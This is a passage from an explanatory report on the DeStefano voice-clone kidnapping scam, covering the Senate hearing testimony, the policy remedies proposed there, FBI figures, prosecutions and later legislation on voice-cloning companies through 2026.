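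In November 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Of these measures, it comes closest to the consequences DeStefano asked for. But the maximum for wire fraud was already 20 years, and a scammer who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care about a higher one. Prosecutors would also have to prove the use of AI to get the longer sentence.

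Arizona passed a digital impersonation law in 2024, largely because of worries about election deepfakes. It lets people bring civil suits over published fake recordings or images of themselves, so it too is a poor match for a private ransom call. Arizona's extortion law still fits such a call better.

Congress remains interested in the issue. In testimony to the Senate Aging Committee, Ferraro (2026) asked listeners to consider how often that day they had relied on a loved one's voice before sharing something valuable. DeStefano had asked senators almost the same question three years earlier.

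### Official figures and prosecutions

The FBI now counts AI scams separately. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the bureau's report for 2025 lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. AARP says older adults lost $352 million of that, and that the total includes calls that use a cloned voice to fake a relative in distress.

As PPC Land explains, this count includes every kind of scheme in which a complaint refers to AI. It therefore doesn't measure calls like DeStefano's alone. The average loss is about $40,000, far more than virtual kidnappers usually collect, which suggests that investment and business frauds account for much of the money. Victims often can't tell whether scammers used AI, so the count partly measures what people believe. It also leaves out everyone who called the local police, heard that the call was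 a prank and gave up.

Even with those caveats, AI-related cases made up only about 2% of internet crime complaints in 2025 and about 4% of losses. PPC Land gives the totals for all internet crime that year as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion.

Similar calls have continued. Y102.5 Charleston's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) describes a mother who lost $5,400 to one. The item, which is tagged "AI-assisted", presents the voice cloning as fact, much as other outlets did with DeStefano.

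Federal prosecutors regularly use the old statutes. TRAC's *Sec. 875. Interstate communications*, from a group that compiles federal enforcement data, lists 170 convictions under that section between October 2025 and March 2026, or nearly one a day. TRAC's *Sec. 1343. Fraud by wire, radio, or television* lists 1,380 convictions for wire fraud over the same six months. These figures cover all kinds of threats and frauds, and don't show how many cases involved a fake kidnapping or a cloned voice.

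Prosecutions over voice-clone calls to families are much harder to find than those over attacks on companies. In November 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million, according to Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The charges include conspiracy and money laundering. Police arrested all three in Europe, where they await extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). American authorities can evidently pursue AI impersonation suspects across borders. The alleged theft was roughly 2,600 times the amount that DeStefano's callers asked for and never received.

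## The senators' questions and the other remedies proposed

DeStefano wanted consequences for the men who had called her, but much of the hearing was about other issues. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the senators discussed facial recognition, biased algorithms, China and social media companies' liability for what their users post. The other witnesses proposed remedies for all of these, but only some would have helped someone receiving a ransom call like hers. The most popular, a national privacy law, would probably have done little for her.

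### What the senators asked

According to The Sociable, nobody questioned DeStefano until the end of the hearing, when she said that "not all AI is evil". This was consistent with her opening testimony, which described AI as changing the world "some for good and some for evil", although she had also told the senators that there was no limit to the evil AI can enable.

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes her answer at greater length. She said it was "really inspiring" to hear about the good uses of AI, and mentioned education and access to specialised medicine, both of which the witnesses had discussed that afternoon. She did not want to be "horribly negative about AI", and called her own experience "the tragic side" of it. Neither outlet names the senator or gives the question. Her answer fits her request to punish people who misuse AI rather than ban the technology.

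The press reports don't mention any senator asking exactly what the police had told DeStefano, whether anyone had recorded the ransom call, or what might have convinced her sooner that her daughter was safe, though she was the only witness who could have answered. Ossoff responded to her story by saying that he and his colleagues needed to make such scams "criminal" and "severely punishable", although they already were both.

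His own example of harm from AI was the case of a Georgia man who had spent six days in jail because of a false facial recognition match. When senators asked how Congress should protect civil liberties and consumers, Givens suggested working with agencies that already had authority, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Existing law and better-equipped police

In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) came closest to answering DeStefano's complaint. She wrote that prosecutors could charge people who use AI for scams with fraud, extortion or harassment. Victims could also sue, including for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which describes DeStefano's injury better than fraud does. Givens argued that generative AI had made old harms "cheaper, faster, and more effective" without creating new ones, so Congress should first check how existing laws apply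 and then fill any gaps.

Givens's view of the law contradicted what the police had told DeStefano. If the officers had shared it, they would have had a reason to open an investigation. An investigation would not have helped during the call, and the police might never have found the callers.

According to Gizmodo, Givens also said that the police should have tools to detect fakes so that they can respond to cases like DeStefano's. But the police would have needed a recording of the ransom call, and there seems to be none. The 911 dispatcher recognised the scam during the call without a detector, but she had no way to make DeStefano believe her. A detector could even have made things worse if an accomplice did the crying, because it would have correctly reported a human voice, and a frightened parent might take that as proof that the kidnapping was real.

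Blackburn proposed extending stalking and harassment laws to cover online spaces. This would have added almost nothing in DeStefano's case, since Arizona already had a law against terrifying someone by phone and stalking laws usually require repeated conduct. DeStefano worried that someone had been stalking her family online. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, a broader law might have mattered.

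### A federal privacy law

Senators from both parties agreed on privacy. Ossoff closed the hearing by calling a national privacy law "an urgent task" and saying that without one, efforts to control the abuse of AI would be "substantially reduced".

Givens called for federal limits on collecting, sharing and using personal information. American privacy rules are a patchwork of state laws and laws for particular industries, and they rely on "notice and choice," in which a company describes what it will do with people's data and they agree to it. She argued that this consent means little given how AI uses the data. She also pointed out that people make deepfakes from private photos and recordings. Presumably, less data in circulation would leave forgers with less material.

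That reasoning is weak for this call, because a privacy law mainly restrains businesses and the callers may not have needed a business to get the girl's voice. If they took it from her public Instagram account or a school interview, somebody had published it deliberately. If they called her and recorded her saying hello, the only company involved was the phone network.

Blackburn later offered a better argument. IAPP's *Senate Commerce Committee ponders accountability for AI assisted scams* reports that she said a privacy law could protect people from the data theft that makes AI scams more realistic. A scammer with stolen data about a family could mention the child's school and sports, but DeStefano's callers seem to have used no such details. A privacy law might have made her phone number harder to find, but that wouldn't stop a scammer who dials at random.

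The agreement did not produce a law. According to IAPP, Republicans objected in 2024 to the American Privacy Rights Act's civil rights protections and its rules on accountability for algorithms. A House committee then cancelled a June session scheduled for work on the bill. Givens had praised similar rules on algorithms in an earlier privacy bill, so the people who agreed at the hearing that America needed a privacy law did not necessarily want the same one. In *Blackburn Fights to Protect Seniors from Skyrocketing Artificial Intelligence Scams* (2024), published by her office, Senator Blackburn was still asking for a privacy standard "which we've never passed". The United States still had no comprehensive privacy law at the start of 2026.

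### Labels, watermarks and detectors

Most of the technical proposals came from Aleksander Mądry. In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he said that he was on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI and was speaking only for himself. His main worry was that AI would damage democratic decision-making, but he also cited DeStefano's experience as an example of the scams that voice impersonation makes possible.

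Mądry's simplest idea was to require a label on any AI-generated content that reaches consumers. He admitted that this works only "as long as this rule was abided by", and a scammer faking a kidnapping will not disclose that the child's voice is artificial. He also warned that people stop reading labels when they see too many, as seems to have happened with cookie notices on websites.

A watermark does not depend on the scammer's honesty. It is a signal that the AI provider builds into the sound, which people can't hear but software can later recognise. To warn DeStefano during the call, it would have had to clear several hurdles:

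1. The callers would have had to use a cloning tool that adds watermarks.
2. The watermark would have had to survive the phone network, which discards much of the detail in a voice.
3. DeStefano's phone or her phone company would have had to check the call for it as she listened.
4. She would have had to believe the warning, though she had already disbelieved the dispatcher.

The absence of a watermark would not have helped DeStefano judge whether the voice was her daughter's, because the callers could have used a tool that doesn't add one or had an accomplice imitate her. A watermark could have been more useful to investigators, who might have used it to identify the company that made the software, but they would still have needed a recording of the call.

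Detectors can also look for traces of AI in sound that has no watermark. Mądry expected an "arms race" with or without watermarks, but a harder one without the AI developer's cooperation. Gizmodo reports that at the hearing he called detection a game of "cat and mouse" in which the attackers are always a few steps ahead. He still thought such tools were worth having because they add "friction", making misuse harder even if they can't prevent it.

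He also suggested certifying genuine content, for example with cryptography that traces a photo to the person who took it. People might then presume that anything without a certificate is fake. Givens supported voluntary certification but opposed requiring it, because that would suppress lawful pictures from people who lack the tools or would be in danger if others could trace their work. Her objection is about publishing and applies less to phone calls. But certification would not have told DeStefano much, since the call came from an unknown number and she already had no proof of its origin.

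Mądry's least technical proposal was that the public stop assuming content is authentic and start assuming it is fake until proven otherwise. This would have helped DeStefano most during the call, because she might have believed the dispatcher. But it is close to the future she had warned about, in which people doubt "the sound of a loved one's voice". It is also dangerous if a parent takes it too literally and hangs up on a child in real trouble. The women at the dance studio responded better by keeping the caller waiting while they used another phone to find the girl.

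By 2026, rules on watermarks had advanced further than federal privacy law, though mostly outside Congress. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large AI providers to build hidden disclosures into the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer a free tool to detect them. Legislators later postponed its start to August 2026. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. In a 2026 letter to Adobe's Shantanu Narayen, Senator Warner's office described voluntary industry efforts and a "patchwork of state laws" as some of the only meaningful measures against manipulated media before that year's midterm elections.

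The AI Fraud Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would have a federal standards agency publish advice on detecting and tracing digital impersonations and update it every year, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. The bill would also create a crime with a maximum sentence of three years, compared with the 20 years already available for wire fraud.

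### China, and how senators used her story

Cain's proposals were mostly about China and had the least to do with DeStefano's case. According to Crowell & Moring, he wanted international standards for AI, penalties for American executives who take part in building Chinese AI, and tighter supply chains to keep American AI chips out of China. None of these would have affected the call or the investigation.

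Blackburn was also worried about China and warned against pausing AI development or regulating it out of existence, because other countries would gain an advantage. A pause would not have stopped scams like the one DeStefano described, since people could already buy voice-cloning software.

Blackburn retold the story on the Senate floor the next day in a speech titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said scammers had cloned the girl's voice and used a "manufactured recording" to try to extort $1 million. She then moved on to Chinese facial recognition and China's plan to dominate AI by 2030, and called for a national data privacy standard. She also said existing laws must be able to adapt to AI, but did not mention that the police had called the incident a prank or that DeStefano wanted such callers punished.

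Blackburn had been campaigning on privacy for years. In April 2019, she and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sent the Federal Trade Commission a letter urging it to investigate Facebook and Google, according to her office's *Data Privacy*. DeStefano's testimony gave her a vivid new example to cite, though a privacy law would not obviously have prevented the scam.

The story came up again that November at the Senate Aging Committee hearing where Schildhorn testified. AZPM's *Kelly warns Congress on the dangers of AI scams* (2023) reports that Mark Kelly, a senator from DeStefano's state, called for a crackdown on scammers who use AI voices. His proposal was closer to what she had asked for.

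### The companies that sell voice cloning

Durbin focused more on the companies that make the tools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's press release *Durbin Questions Witness During Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* recounts his exchange with Givens. He had introduced a bill to hold online companies accountable for child sexual abuse material, and her organisation opposed it. He told her that a company releasing a voice-cloning tool should be able to foresee some of the misuse and should be "legally accountable" if it did not build in enough protection.

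Givens replied that companies afraid of lawsuits might remove lawful content. Durbin said she was putting the market above its victims, and accused Congress of standing by to "watch this poor victim". The release quotes Durbin in whole paragraphs and Givens mostly in fragments, so it probably makes the exchange look more one-sided than it was.

Her objection is stronger against his bill than against liability for cloning tools. A website that hosts millions of posts can't easily judge each one, and may delete too much. A company that sells voice cloning can ask whether the speaker agreed before it makes the clone. In her written testimony, Givens had left developers' liability to the courts, which would have to consider what the developer knew and intended. DeStefano could not have sued anyone without knowing which company's software the callers had used, if they used any. But the threat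 of lawsuits from other victims might have led a company to add a consent check before her callers tried to clone a voice.

Mądry's proposal could also have helped the investigation. Modeled on anti-money-laundering laws, it would require providers of powerful AI to identify their customers, watch for suspicious use and report it to agencies such as the FBI. Police could then have asked the cloning companies whether anyone had generated the words "these bad men have me" around January 20. This could have worked without a recording of the call, provided that the company kept logs and the caller had typed the words into its software. For investigators, this is the most promising of the proposals, though it would also mean that companies keep records of what all their honest customers say.

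Companies were still doing little of this two years later. Consumer Reports told another Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 that it had examined six free or cheap voice-cloning services. Many did not collect identifying information from customers or make them read a consent script aloud. Reading a script live is a good test, because someone with only an Instagram clip of another person's voice can't easily pass it.

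On April 16, 2026, Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire and the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to four companies that sell voice cloning. The committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) names them as ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) suggests such letters can signal where lawmakers may act next.

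In the letters, Hassan asks for information and reports no findings of her own. Her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), relies on Consumer Reports and the news outlet Proof for evidence on consent checks. Consumer Reports found that most of the products it examined had no technical barrier to cloning a voice without permission and only asked users to state that they had the right to clone it. Proof looked at eight services in 2024 and found that most made "little or no attempt" to check for consent.

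Hassan's questions are much more specific than those that reporters described in 2023. She asks ElevenLabs whether customers must record the voice live, whether it blocks phrases that scammers often use, and how many forbidden clones it catches before making them rather than after. She also asks whether the public or the police can detect its watermarks, and about its ban on cloning minors' voices. That ban would have protected DeStefano's daughter, then 15, only if the callers had used ElevenLabs and the company could tell a child's voice from an adult's.

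The letter also describes a New York man who was sentenced to prison in 2025 for stealing about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that their relatives were in trouble. One victim described hearing "my son's voice full of terror". As in DeStefano's case, the letter's evidence for cloning is what the victims say they heard. The New Hampshire case shows that the authorities can catch and punish someone involved in this kind of call, at least when victims have lost money.

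Pressure on the companies continued that June, when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act. The act would make online platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, Senator Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. But platforms would have nothing to remove when a scammer uses a cloned voice in a private phone call.

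In July, the Aging Committee held another hearing on AI scams and released a bipartisan report, according to Senator Gillibrand's office. Winters (2026), a consumer advocate, told the committee that AI companies were marketing powerful tools "with little regard for foreseeable harm". Durbin had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

Even strict rules for these companies would not cover people who run cloning software on their own computers, where no company checks for consent. Hassan's letter quotes security researchers at NCC Group, who found in 2025 that even people with "limited technical and financial means" could get the tools to clone a voice in real time.
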